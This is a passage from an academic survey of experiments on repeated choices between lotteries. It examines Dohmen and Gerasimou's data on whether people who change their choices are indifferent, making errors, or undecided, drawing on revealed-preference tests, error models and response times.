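| {A1, D} | A1 | D | A1 | A1 | A1 | {A1, D} |
| {C1, C2} | deferred | deferred | C1 | deferred | deferred | {C1} |
| {B1, B2} | deferred | deferred | deferred | deferred | deferred | empty |

The first row is Dohmen and Gerasimou's example, and the others are further illustrations. The procedure turns 75 decisions into 15 merged choices and loses some information. In the second row, choosing D once has the same effect as choosing it two or three times would. In the third, the subject deferred four times out of five but ends up with the same merged choice as someone who chose C1 every time. Most deferrals are lost in this way. Of the 486 in total, 185 are accounted for by the 37 merged choices that were empty, and the other 301 do not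 appear in the merged data.

Merging therefore means that an indifferent person no longer fails for switching. But a person who strictly prefers A1 to D and accidentally clicks on D once in five rounds now appears to be indifferent, and may fail because this supposed tie does not fit their other choices.

### Scoring the merged choices

Dohmen and Gerasimou measure how far a subject is from ordinal-utility maximization with a score that Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985. The score is the smallest number of choices one must drop before some ranking fits the rest. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's version, the ranking can have ties, and it fits a menu only if the merged choice contains exactly the best lotteries in that menu.

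In their example, a subject's merged choice is {A1, A2} from both {A1, A2} and {A1, A2, C2}, but only {A1} from {A1, A2, C1, C2}. The first two choices fit a ranking in which A1 and A2 tie and both are better than C2. The third does not, because if A2 is as good as A1, the subject should have chosen it from the largest menu too. The other choices fit the ranking once that menu is dropped, so the score is 1. A strict ranking allows no ties, so both menus from which the subject chose two lotteries would have to be dropped, and the score would be 2.

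Indifference between A1 and A2 is strange because A1 first-order dominates A2, but ordinal utility allows any ranking. The contradiction in the largest menu may also be due to chance. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries and chooses by tossing a fair coin will pick the same one five times in a row with probability 1/16, and the score counts the absence of the other lottery as a mistake.

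To fit expected utility, a subject with a score of zero must also pass the three further tests, applied to the merged choices.

| Test | Menus | Merged choices that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | {A1, A2}, {A2, D} | Only A1 from {A1, A2} and only D from {A2, D} |
| Independence | {B1, B2}, {C1, C2} | Only B1 and only C1; only B2 and only C2; both lotteries from both menus; or empty in both |
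| Stable attitudes to risk | {A1, D}, {D, B1}, {A1, B1} | Only the dominant lottery in all three; only the dominated one in all three; both lotteries in all three; or empty in all three |

A subject who always defers can thus pass the tests of independence and stable attitudes, but not the test of first-order dominance.

### How many subjects fit

Of the 308 subjects, 80 had a score of zero, which means that a single ranking fits all 75 of that subject's decisions. For 46 of these 80 subjects, the ranking has to include ties.

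| Theory | Strict ranking | Ranking with ties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, all 15 menus | 34 | 46 | 80 (26%) |
| Expected utility, nine pairs only | 36 | 33 | 69 (22%) |
| Expected utility, all 15 menus | 32 | 21 | 53 (17%) |

An analyst who allowed only strict preferences would have discarded those 46 people as irrational. Dohmen and Gerasimou concluded in April 2025 that changed choices often stem from rational indifference. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, they wrote more cautiously that subjects were "compatible" with utility maximization under weak preferences. The data support the more cautious wording. Of the 34 subjects with a strict ranking, 32 also fit expected utility, but only 21 of the 46 with ties did. The other 25 made choices that fit a ranking with ties but failed at least one of the three further tests.

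Of the 53 expected-utility maximizers, 52 were risk averse by the stable-attitudes test and one was risk neutral. This is weaker evidence that risk neutrality is rare than it looks, because a risk-neutral subject can pass only if their five choices display every tie. For instance, they must pick each lottery in {A1, B1, B2, D} at least once in five tries, and someone who picks at random does this less than a quarter of the time.

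Across all the separate rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou counted 136 violations of transitivity among A1, D and B1, more than in any other set of three lotteries they tested, although second-order dominance ranks every pair. They also suggest that risk-neutral subjects might explain this. Risk neutrality may explain some of the violations, since a risk-neutral person would sometimes choose in a circle among these lotteries, but it does not explain why this set produced the most. B2 has the same mean, so the same person would choose in a circle just as often in the three sets that include B2, where the counts were only 79, 97 and 99.

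### Where the ties are

The rankings that Dohmen and Gerasimou recovered show which lotteries the expected-utility maximizers treated as equal. Two rankings fit 29 of the 53 subjects, and neither contains a tie between lotteries that appeared in the same menu. A third fits another 20. It places A1 above D and D above B1, but ties B1 with B2 and C1 with C2. These 20 and the one risk-neutral subject are the only expected-utility maximizers with ties, 21 in all. So apart from the risk-neutral subject, everyone in this group who switched did so in the menus {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}, not between A1, D and B1.

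A sensible person could do exactly this if they dislike the chance of leaving with nothing but are otherwise risk neutral. Such a person might have a utility of 0 for nothing and 10 + x for any prize x in the experiment. B1 and B2 have the same mean and the same .25 chance of paying nothing, so both have an expected utility of 19.5. C1 and C2 both have an expected utility of 9.75. A1 and D are less likely than B1 to pay nothing, and their expected utilities are 21 and 20.5. This utility function is concave over the prizes, though not strictly.

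Someone who finds B1 and B2 too hard to compare and picks one blindly could also make the same choices, and the experiment can barely distinguish that person from someone who is indifferent. Every other menu that contains both B1 and B2 also contains A1 or D, which these subjects prefer. The only other menu with both C1 and C2 contains A1. The experiment therefore provides almost no data for checking that a tie holds across menus, the requirement that was meant to answer Davidson and Marschak. Only the independence test links the two menus, and a person who picks blindly in both will usually pass it.

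A second analysis, in which Dohmen and Gerasimou merged only the last two rounds, makes the 20 subjects harder to understand. They found 83 expected-utility maximizers, two of whom had ties. If the 20 subjects had been tossing fair coins in {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}, five or six of them should have switched in both menus between the fourth and fifth rounds, and would have counted as expected-utility maximizers with ties. But the only ties among the 83 were in {A1, B2}. The expected ties are also missing from the first two rounds, where only one expected-utility maximizer had a tie, in {B2, D}. Perhaps the 20 did not choose afresh each time, or perhaps the two analyses applied slightly different rules.

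### Compliance with each condition

Most subjects failed somewhere. The counts below also come from the merged choices.

| Condition | Subjects who comply | Where a violation can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing something from every menu at least once | 286 (93%) | 15 menus |
| First-order dominance | 282 (92%) | 2 menus |
| Independence | 194 (63%) | 1 pair of menus |
| Stable attitudes to risk | 178 (58%) | 3 pairs of menus |
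| Transitivity | 156 (51%) | 5 sets of three lotteries |
| Contraction consistency | 153 (50%) | 20 pairs of menus |
| Weak axiom of revealed preference | 88 (29%) | More than 20 pairs of menus |

Subjects had one opportunity to violate independence and five to violate transitivity, so Dohmen and Gerasimou caution against concluding that people find independence easier to obey. A test that uses more decisions is also harder to pass. Suppose a strictly risk-averse subject makes a slip in 5% of decisions, whatever the menu. They will pass the independence test, which uses ten decisions, about 65% of the time, but the stable-attitudes test, which uses fifteen, only about 47% of the time. The menus also differ in difficulty, since it is much easier to see that A1 is better than A2 than to see that B1 is a safer version of B2.

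How subjects failed is more informative than how often they failed. Among the 152 who violated transitivity, nobody had a strict cycle, always choosing p over q, q over r and r over p. Many of the violations must therefore involve merged choices that contain both lotteries in a pair. For example, a subject might switch between A1 and D and between D and B1, but always choose A1 over B1. Nobody always chose the dominated lottery in a pair ranked by first-order dominance either.

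One explanation is that people do not notice small differences. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, models a person who is willing to choose x from a menu as long as

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y) for every y in the menu,

where δ(y) is a threshold that a difference must exceed before it rules out x. Take someone whose utility is the square root of the prize. A1 is better than D by about .09, D is better than B1 by .19, and A1 is better than B1 by .28. With a threshold of .2, this person switches in {A1, D} and {D, B1} but never in {A1, B1}. Their strict preferences are transitive, but their apparent ties are not. They would fail the merged test, and reading their changed choices as true indifference would be a mistake, since they are better off with A1 than with D.

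### When indifference can explain changing choices

With unlimited repetitions, an observer would know the probability P(x, S) that a person chooses x from the menu S. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, work out which probabilities indifference could produce. They call a person's choices "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that, for every menu S,

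P(x, S) > 0 if and only if x is one of the best items in S.

The person may break ties in any way, and differently in each menu, but they must choose every best item some of the time and never choose anything else. The ranking is unique if it exists, and choices from pairs are enough to find it. If the person always chooses x over y, x is better, and if they sometimes choose each, the two are equally good.

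Two axioms characterize such behaviour:

- *Stochastic Chernoff axiom.* If the person sometimes chooses x from a menu, they sometimes choose it from any smaller menu that still contains x.
- *Stochastic β-axiom.* If the person sometimes chooses y from a menu that also contains x, and sometimes chooses x over y when only those two are on offer, then they sometimes choose x from the larger menu.

The Chernoff axiom is contraction consistency for probabilities. The β-axiom requires ties to carry over to larger menus. Of the two, the subject with a Houtman–Maks score of 1 violates the β-axiom, because they sometimes choose A2 over A1 but never choose A2 from the menu of four.

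The proof that these axioms suffice uses the same idea as merging. Let C(S) be the set of items chosen from S with positive probability. If P satisfies the two axioms, then C satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, and the ranking follows from a standard theorem. Merged choices are an estimate of C(S) from five observations.

Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that passing is necessary for indifference but not sufficient, because the definition ignores how large the probabilities are. Suppose a person chooses x over y 99% of the time, whether or not z is also available, and never chooses z over either. These choices satisfy both axioms, with x and y equal and z below them. The person may be indifferent and habitually break ties in favour of x, but it is more natural to think that they prefer x and choose y by mistake or in an unusual mood. The test gives the same result for a 50–50 split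 in both menus, where indifference would be the obvious explanation.

The definition does exclude some behaviour. If a person chooses evenly between x and y and evenly between x and z, but always takes y over z, then no ranking fits, because x would have to rank equal to both y and z while y ranks above z. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more reasonable to suppose that this person cannot decide how x compares with the other two. But anyone who chooses every item from every menu with some positive probability always satisfies the definition. A person who always tries to pick the best lottery, but has a small chance of picking any other by mistake, would therefore appear indifferent between everything after enough repetitions.

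### Why universal indifference does not explain everything

Lim and Strzalecki excluded ties because complete indifference is consistent with any choices, and the same objection applies here. Dziewulski makes this point about utility maximization in general. A theory that allows ties is testable only if something establishes that a person strictly prefers some lotteries to others.

Dominance lets a researcher infer some strict preferences from ordinary choices. Dziewulski has the researcher specify in advance which options are objectively better than others, such as lotteries that first-order dominate them, and requires that nobody choose an option when a better one is available. A subject who chooses B2 from {A1, B2} likes B2 at least as much as A1, and A1 dominates A2, so the subject must strictly prefer B2 to A2, even though no menu offers the two together. A cycle of weak preferences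 is then acceptable, because the subject may be indifferent among all the options in it, but a cycle with even one strict preference is a contradiction.

Dominance rules out universal indifference, but in this experiment indifference can still explain almost anything a subject does with A1, D, B1 and B2. Ten of the 15 menus contain only lotteries with equal means, so every choice from them is a best choice for a person with u(x) = x. The other five menus are {A1, A2}, {A2, D}, {A1, A2, C1}, {A1, A2, C2} and {A1, A2, C1, C2}, and in each of them either A1 or D has the highest mean. A subject who always takes the lottery with the highest mean in those five can therefore choose anything from the other ten, in all five rounds, and still be consistent with risk-neutral expected-utility maximization.

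Dohmen and Gerasimou rule out most of these explanations by also drawing conclusions from the lotteries that subjects never chose. They require the merged choice to equal the set of best lotteries, whereas Dziewulski requires only that each observed choice belong to that set. Under their requirement, someone who is indifferent between all lotteries has to pick every lottery from every menu at least once, and someone who takes A1 from {A1, D} five times out of five strictly prefers it to D. This is how 228 subjects could fail the test of ordinal utility even with ties allowed. But strict preference is a strong conclusion to draw from five decisions. If a person would choose D over A1 one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that they never choose D in five rounds and so appear to strictly prefer A1. If they do choose D once, they will appear to be indifferent.

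## The view that changed choices are errors that fade with practice

Someone who strictly prefers A1 to D may still choose D sometimes, because they misread a probability, lose concentration or have not yet worked out what they want. If so, a changed choice means at least one of the two was a mistake, and mistakes should become rarer as people get used to the menus. An indifferent person who chooses by tossing a coin would change their choice as often at the end of an experiment as at the beginning.

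Some of the changes in the main experiment were almost certainly mistakes. In the first round, 21 of the 308 subjects chose a first-order dominated lottery, such as A2 when A1 was on offer, and only 9 did in the last round. Nobody who prefers more money to less is indifferent between A1 and A2, and Dohmen and Gerasimou accept that a subject who chose A2 in the first round and A1 afterwards had corrected an error. It is harder to say whether the far more common changes between A1, D and B1 were also errors, and the answer depends partly on how one thinks errors arise.

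### Three models of error

In the simplest model, a person has a strict ranking of the lotteries and slips at the same rate on every menu. With a slip rate of 10%, someone who prefers A1 to D takes A1 nine times in ten and changes between two showings of the menu with probability 2 × .1 × .9 = .18. Over five showings, they have a 41% chance of slipping at least once, in which case the merged choice contains both lotteries and the person appears indifferent. The lottery they choose most often in the five showings is the wrong one less than 1% of the time. Lim and Strzalecki use this majority rule on choices13k, a large dataset in which people faced each pair of lotteries five times.

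Economists more often assume that people make more errors when two lotteries are close in value. In a Fechnerian model, as Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, define it, the probability of choosing X over Y is

F(U(X) − U(Y)),

where U is expected utility and F is an increasing function that equals one-half at zero. The popular logit version is 1/(1 + e^(−β[U(X) − U(Y)])), and a larger β means less noise. Take a person whose utility is the square root of the prize, with β = 10. A1 is better than D by .093, so they choose it 72% of the time. It is better than B1 by .278, so they choose it over B1 94% of the time.

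In a random-utility model, a person draws a new strict ranking of the lotteries from a fixed distribution at each decision and always chooses the available lottery that ranks highest. Random expected utility is the special case in which every possible draw is an expected-utility ranking. Suppose someone has the utility function √x in 80% of decisions and x² in the other 20%. They choose the dominant lottery 80% of the time from each of the pairs {A1, D}, {D, B1} and {A1, B1}, but they never choose A2 over A1, because both utility functions increase with money.

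These examples give the following chances of a change between two showings of a menu.

| Model | {A1, D} | {D, B1} | {A1, B1} | {A1, A2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slip rate of 10% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Logit noise, β = 10, utility √x | 41% | 23% | 11% | 8% |
| Random expected utility, 80% √x and 20% x² | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0% |

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prefer random expected utility to a model that adds independent noise to the value of each lottery. The ranking of lotteries in the noise model almost never has the expected-utility form, and it can put a first-order dominated lottery on top. Random expected utility avoids both problems, but it cannot account for the subjects who took A2 over A1. Sung and Wincelberg point out that if every utility function a person might draw is risk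 averse, the person never takes the riskier of two lotteries ranked by second-order dominance, so researchers who use such models often add a small slip rate. Without slips, random expected utility can explain changes between A1 and D only if the person is sometimes risk seeking.

None of the three models requires exact ties. In standard random-utility models, two lotteries have equal utility with probability zero. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) describes indifference in these models as thin, because an arbitrarily small change in utility breaks it.

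### Estimating error from repeated choices

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error approach uses repetition to estimate how often people err. It assumes that each person has a true preference when a menu appears twice in the same session, and that everyone errs on that menu with the same probability e, independently each time. Let a fraction p of people truly prefer A1 to D. Then

- a fraction p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e² choose A1 both times,
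- a fraction pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)² choose D both times, and
- a fraction 2e(1 − e) change.

The share of people who change their choice does not depend on p, the share who prefer A1, so it gives the error rate e. The shares who choose A1 twice and D twice then give p. If 52% choose A1 twice, 16% choose D twice and 32% change, then e is .2 and p is .8. Counting choices would give A1 a share of 68%, which understates the 80% who prefer it.

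The same method can estimate how many people truly have cyclic preferences and how many only appear to because they erred. Researchers sometimes disagree about the result. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2022) cites one such exchange. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported "predictably intransitive preferences" in 2018, Birnbaum reanalysed their data with a true-and-error model in 2020, and Butler replied that same year. The method also does not model indifference separately. Someone who is indifferent and chooses by tossing a coin looks like a person with an error rate of one-half, and if such people are mixed in with careful choosers, the model attributes a moderate error rate to everybody.

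### The results round by round

Dohmen and Gerasimou also tested each of the five rounds separately against strict preferences. The table gives numbers of subjects out of 308, except in the last row.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a strict ranking | 106 | 129 | 143 | 161 | 177 |
| Fit a strict ranking after dropping at most one decision | 173 | 202 | 211 | 225 | 242 |
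| Fit expected utility with strict preferences | 74 | 85 | 99 | 111 | 123 |
| Violate first-order dominance | 21 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Violate independence | 98 | 84 | 87 | 85 | 76 |
| Violate stable attitudes to risk | 112 | 106 | 96 | 101 | 80 |
| Violate transitivity | 77 | 67 | 64 | 56 | 36 |
| Violate contraction consistency | 190 | 153 | 146 | 122 | 101 |
| Violate the weak axiom | 186 | 151 | 137 | 119 | 97 |
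| Mean response time (seconds) | 20.7 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The numbers of ordinal-utility maximizers and expected-utility maximizers each rose by two-thirds. Subjects improved without feedback, and the comparison is fair because the first and last rounds had the same order. The successes were not due to luck, since when Dohmen and Gerasimou simulated subjects who chose at random, only about one in forty was fewer than two decisions away from fitting a strict ranking.

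Compliance with contraction consistency and the weak axiom improved in every round, but violations of stable attitudes barely fell until the last. The three menus for testing stable attitudes appeared within a few screens of each other in the first and last rounds, but were spread over 45 decisions in the middle rounds. Subjects may find it easier to be consistent when they can remember what they just chose, so the order of the menus may explain part of the last-round drop from 101 violators to 80. The order cannot explain the drop from 112 to 80 between the first and last rounds. The evidence of improvement is weaker for independence. The drop from 98 violators to 76 has a p-value of .060, though it is significant at the 5% level in a regression that accounts for repeated observations of each person.

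Subjects' rankings also became more stable. Among subjects who fit a strict ranking in both the first and second rounds, 42 of 81 had the same ranking in both. For the fourth and fifth rounds, 99 of 141 did. Among expected-utility maximizers, the corresponding figures were 38 of 45 and 82 of 86.

Indifference alone does not easily explain this kind of improvement, since someone who chooses by tossing a coin would not become more consistent with practice. But greater consistency does not prove that people discovered a preference they had all along. A subject could instead adopt the rule of taking the lottery least likely to pay nothing. This rule is quick to apply and picks out a single lottery in 13 of the 15 menus. In the other two, {B1, B2} and {C1, C2}, the lotteries tie. Dohmen and Gerasimou interpret the faster responses as a sign that subjects were discovering or constructing their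 preferences, but subjects would also have sped up if they had found a shortcut or simply got used to the screen. The first menu, {A1, A2}, took 30 seconds on average even though the choice is easy. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, Dohmen and Gerasimou write that subjects "converged" to utility maximization, which is a weaker claim than the learning they described in the earlier title and abstract.

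Cognitive test scores give the error view some further support. One would expect people with higher cognitive ability to make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason for them to be indifferent less often. The 78 subjects whose choices fit a strict ranking in the last round but not the first answered 63% of the 16 test questions correctly, against 58% for the 117 whose choices fit one in neither round (p = .036). Verbal reasoning had the clearest link with consistency overall. The differences are small, though, and Dohmen and Gerasimou call this part of their analysis exploratory.

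### What subjects preferred after changing their choice

After the 75 decisions, the experimenters went back to each pair from which a subject had chosen different lotteries in the first and last rounds. They showed the subject the pair again and asked which lottery the subject now preferred, if either, without revealing which one the subject had chosen first. The subject could name a lottery or answer "I don't know which one I prefer".

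| Pair | Subjects who reversed | Prefer first choice | Prefer last choice | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, D} | 72 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| {D, B1} | 75 | 24.0% | 74.7% | 1.3% |
| {A1, B1} | 69 | 18.8% | 79.7% | 1.5% |
| All nine pairs | 494 reversals | 25.5% | 71% | 3.5% |

These answers rule out a constant slip rate. Under that model, anyone who reversed slipped exactly once and was as likely to do so in the last round as in the first, so the two choices should be equally popular afterwards. A falling slip rate fits much better. If subjects slipped in 18% of first-round decisions and 8% of last-round decisions, we would expect about 51 people in each pair to have corrected an early slip and 20 to have made a late one. Across the three pairs in the table, an average of 52 people preferred their last choice and 19 their first.

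The same slip rates imply that about 136 subjects would violate stable attitudes in the first round and 68 in the last. The actual numbers were 112 and 80, including a few subjects who had deferred rather than slipped. Behaviour therefore improved less than the stated preferences suggest. Perhaps some subjects remembered their latest choice and stood by it. The question also had no option for subjects who considered the lotteries equally good, so they had to name one or say they did not know.

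### Learning in earlier experiments

Dohmen and Gerasimou summarize three earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether people become more consistent without feedback. John Hey (2001) showed 53 subjects the same 100 pairs of lotteries five times, at least two days apart, and reported no evidence that they learned to choose more rationally. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006) divided 52 students into two groups and tested independence over 15 rounds, with different lotteries each time. Students in one group saw their chosen lottery played out after every decision, and their choices tended to converge to expected utility. Students in the other group could learn only by thinking, and their choices did not converge. Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt (2015) found learning by thought alone when they showed 54 students 20 pairs four times. As the experiment went on, the students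 violated independence less often, reversed fewer choices between the same safe and risky lotteries, and were less affected by whether a prize appeared as one outcome or was split into two.

The new experiment has about six times as many subjects as any of these, so it could detect improvements that the others would have missed. Unlike van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment, it also repeats identical menus within one session, which may help subjects remember their answers, whereas Hey's subjects had days to forget theirs. Until someone tests the subjects again after a delay, or with new lotteries, we cannot tell how much of the convergence is due to memory.

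Practice may also change what people want. Art and Haruvy (2017), whose experiment Dohmen and Gerasimou also describe, did give their 60 subjects feedback. They found that the subjects' attitudes to risk were generally unstable between rounds and moved towards risk neutrality. If a person's preferences change, an early choice and a different later one can both be correct when the person makes them.

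### Reversals and utility gaps

The three pairs in the stable-attitudes test can be used to compare the error models, because the gaps in expected utility for {A1, D}, {D, B1} and {A1, B1} are always in the ratio 1:2:3. If people err more when utilities are close, {A1, D} should produce the most reversals and {A1, B1} the fewest. This ordering holds for every individual with a strict preference in these pairs, whatever their utility function and level of noise, so it should also hold for the total number of reversals.

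The numbers of reversals between the first and last rounds were 72, 75 and 69. A group of 308 people who all chose like the logit person described above would have produced about 125, 72 and 34. A slip rate that is the same for all menus predicts equal numbers, even if the rate falls over time. So does random expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki call the relevant condition strong linearity. It is the counterpart of strong independence for choice frequencies, and it requires people to choose the dominant lottery equally often in all three pairs. Risk-neutral subjects tossing fair coins would also produce equal numbers.

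The order of the menus is one of several reasons not to reject the second model on this evidence. In the first round, subjects saw {D, B1} fourth, {A1, B1} sixth and {A1, D} later. They spent an average of 21.8, 16.3 and 13.5 seconds on them, so they were still getting used to the task. Extra practice may have reduced the errors in {A1, D} and hidden the effect of its smaller gap.

Differences between people can also flatten the pattern. Suppose that 163 subjects never err in these pairs, while the other 145 are so close to risk neutral that their choices are almost random, with β times the utility gap equal to .1, .2 and .3. The logit model then predicts about 72, 72 and 71 reversals. These predictions fit the observed counts at least as well as a constant slip rate does.

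Finally, the noise may vary with the menu. Sung and Wincelberg discuss a more flexible family of models in which the probability of choosing X over Y is

F([U(X) − U(Y)] / σ(X, Y)),

where σ measures the noise in that particular comparison. A1 and D have very similar probabilities, which might make it easier to see how they differ. If σ grows in proportion to the differences in probabilities, it is also in the ratio 1:2:3 and cancels the utility gaps exactly.

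Reversals in all nine pairs suggest that difficulty matters as well as value. The gaps in this table are for the utility function √x.

| Pair | Gap in expected utility | Reversals from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| {A1, B2} | .324 | 38 |
| {A1, A2} | .316 | 15 |
| {A1, B1} | .278 | 69 |
| {B2, D} | .232 | 44 |
| {A2, D} | .224 | 2 |
| {D, B1} | .185 | 75 |
| {A1, D} | .093 | 72 |
| {B1, B2} | .047 | 86 |
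| {C1, C2} | .023 | 93 |

Reversals are most common in the two pairs with the smallest gaps, as expected under Fechnerian noise. But 44 people reversed in {B2, D} and only two in {A2, D}, although the gaps are nearly the same. D is visibly better than A2 because it has a lower chance of paying nothing and a higher chance of paying 20. It takes some arithmetic to see that a risk-averse person should prefer D to B2.

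Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns against drawing such conclusions from pooled data. In a snack-food experiment that Si reanalysed, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, but only 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If everyone had the same tastes and erred only because values were close, the last figure should have been the highest. The pattern could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or because some people always prefer fruit and most of the rest like KitKat best, with nobody making errors. Differences in taste could also explain the lottery data. For a risk-neutral person, D is worth 1 more than A2 and the same as B2, so subjects close to risk neutrality would often reverse in {B2, D} and seldom in {A2, D}, even if they found both comparisons equally easy.

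Separating these explanations would require looking at how each subject divided their five choices in each pair, rather than how many subjects reversed. Even then, five choices give only a rough estimate of a subject's choice probabilities.

### Random utility and response times

Dohmen and Gerasimou also checked two implications of random-utility theory to see how many subjects could be random-utility maximizers. The first, regularity, is that adding lotteries to a menu never makes a person more likely to choose one that was already there. For example, someone who takes D from {A1, D} once in five showings must not take it from {A1, B1, B2, D} twice. The second is that the subject never defers. Of the 308 subjects, 68 met both conditions, and 65 of these were among the 80 whose merged choices fit a ranking with ties allowed.

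Dohmen and Gerasimou conclude that the two theories are often interchangeable. Part of this overlap is automatic, because a person with a strict ranking who never changes or defers satisfies both theories, and up to 34 of the 65 may be of this kind. The choice of theory matters for the at least 31 who did have ties. Under one theory they are indifferent between some lotteries, and under the other they have a strict preference at every moment, but not always the same one.

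The regularity test is also very strict with so few observations. A random-utility maximizer who ranks D first in 20% of decisions and A1 first in the rest chooses D with probability .2 from both {A1, D} and {A1, B1, B2, D}. Yet there is a 34% chance that this person chooses D more often in the five choices from the larger menu than in the five from the smaller one, which counts as a violation. The experiment contains about 20 such comparisons, so many random-utility maximizers would fail. Those who pass are mostly people who seldom change their choices, and almost any theory fits them. Lim and Strzalecki note more generally that conditions on choice probabilities apply to long-run frequencies and can fail by chance when each question appears only a few times.

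Dohmen and Gerasimou used response times to separate the two readings, relying on earlier findings that people usually decide faster when their preference is clear. The 15 subjects who fit a ranking with ties but not random utility took an average of 10.3 seconds per decision, while the 65 who fit both took 12.6. Dohmen and Gerasimou then divided the 65 at 10.67 seconds, the median of the 15 subjects' average times. They labelled the 40 faster subjects "more likely deterministic" and the 25 slower ones "more likely random". Among the 42 who fit both random utility and expected utility, a similar calculation gave 28 and 14.

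This classification is weak evidence. The rule uses a median, so it would also call about half of the 15 reference subjects "more likely random", even though those subjects define the deterministic type. The experiment has no reference group known to have random preferences. Response times also depend on things other than preference, and subjects with better verbal reasoning answered faster. Most importantly, if people are slow when two lotteries are close in value, an indifferent person should be slow too, so a long response time cannot distinguish an exact tie from a near one. Dohmen and Gerasimou acknowledge that their design, with its larger menus and option to defer, is unsuited to testing directly how speed relates to clear preferences.

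### How noise produces false violations

Noise can often make an expected-utility maximizer seem to violate independence. The person with square-root utility and β = 10 prefers B1 to B2 and C1 to C2, but both gaps are small, so they choose B1 only 61% of the time and C1 only 56%. Their two choices disagree in nearly half of all rounds, and each disagreement counts as a violation. Between 76 and 98 subjects violated independence in each round of the experiment, and noise of this size could account for all of them.

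Comparing how often people choose each lottery, instead of classifying single pairs of choices, does not by itself solve the problem. Lim and Strzalecki illustrate this, and their remedy of making the differences equal, with an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979). People choose first between an 80% chance of 4 and a certain 3, then between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. The second pair divides each chance of winning by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both pairs. In the first pair, 20% of people chose the lottery paying 4, compared with 65% in the second.

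For someone with u(x) = x, the gamble on 4 is better by .20 in the first pair but by only .05 in the second. With logit noise and β = 10, this person takes it 88% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second, although their preference has not changed. Lim and Strzalecki therefore replace the 80% gamble with a lottery that pays 4 with probability .20, 3 with probability .75 and nothing with probability .05. Its expected value is 3.05, which exceeds a certain 3 by .05, the same gap as in the second pair. The differences in probabilities between the two lotteries are also the same in both pairs, so the gaps are equal for every utility function. An expected-utility maximizer with independent noise and a random-expected-utility maximizer must each choose the riskier lottery equally often in both pairs. If the frequencies differ by more than sampling error, neither model is correct. If they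 are equal, some other theory may still be true, since it may agree with expected utility for these lotteries.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a different remedy that works with existing data. They require only that the lottery chosen more than half the time in one pair correspond to the one chosen more than half the time in the other. In the models they consider, noise can move a person's choice frequencies towards one-half but not past it. Of 143 studies in a recent survey, 78% show the common ratio effect, the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found, by the usual criterion. By the majority criterion, 41% show it and 7% show the opposite. In newer data from McGranaghan and colleagues (2024), who used a wider range of lotteries, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that earlier experimenters had concentrated on the lotteries most likely to produce the effect.

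Both remedies could be used with ranked lotteries. In the present experiment, for example, one could check whether subjects who usually chose B1 over B2 also usually chose C1 over C2. A single mistake would then rarely make an expected-utility maximizer look like a violator, whereas it can in both the round-by-round test and the merged data.

### Risk aversion and the number of safe choices

Sung and Wincelberg show that, under standard models of noise, a person who takes the dominant lottery more often is not necessarily more risk averse. In their example, Anne and Bob both have the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where a larger r means more aversion to risk. Anne has r = .8 and Bob has r = .3, and Bob's choices are also noisier. Offered 8 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 12, Anne takes the certain amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts are tripled, Bob takes the safe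 option more often than Anne (65% against 62%), even though he is less risk averse and neither person's attitude to risk has changed.

This happens because the utility gaps grow with the stakes, Bob's faster than Anne's, while the noise stays the same size. Multiplying every prize by k multiplies Anne's gap by k^.2 and Bob's by k^.7. At large enough stakes, Bob's gap in favor of the safe option is therefore larger relative to the noise than Anne's, even though she would pay proportionally more to avoid the risk.

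Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals must occur for any two people with different levels of risk aversion in this family of utility functions, even if each person has their own form of Fechnerian noise and that noise varies smoothly from menu to menu. More generally, if A is more risk averse than B and both have smooth, strictly concave utility functions, reversals must occur somewhere when the ratio u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) has no upper limit. When the ratio has an upper limit, some forms of noise produce no reversals. They regard the prediction of reversals as a fault in the usual models, and cite an experiment by David Bruner (2017) in which more risk-averse people chose the dominated lottery less often.

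In the same model, Anne would choose A1 from {A1, D} 68% of the time and Bob 55%. If the prizes were 0, 200 and 400 instead of 0, 10 and 20, Anne would choose A1 81% of the time and Bob 86%. A subject who chooses D twice in five showings may therefore be more risk averse than one who chooses it once. The number of safe choices ranks people by risk aversion only if we also know how noisy each person's choices are.

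## The view that people are undecided or prefer to mix

Someone may take A1 from {A1, D} on one occasion and D on another for reasons other than indifference or error. They may be unable to rank the two lotteries. They may prefer one, but too slightly to notice the difference. Or they may want to spread their choices over both because they like a combination of A1 and D better than either alone. Any of these people could make the same five choices from {A1, D} as someone who is indifferent, but they would choose differently from other menus.

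### Indecision and small improvements

A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) describes the multi-utility model as one of the most popular models of incomplete preferences. In this model, a person has several utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. For example, a person with the utility functions √x and x² has no preference between A1 and D, and may choose either, because A1 is better than D under √x and worse under x².

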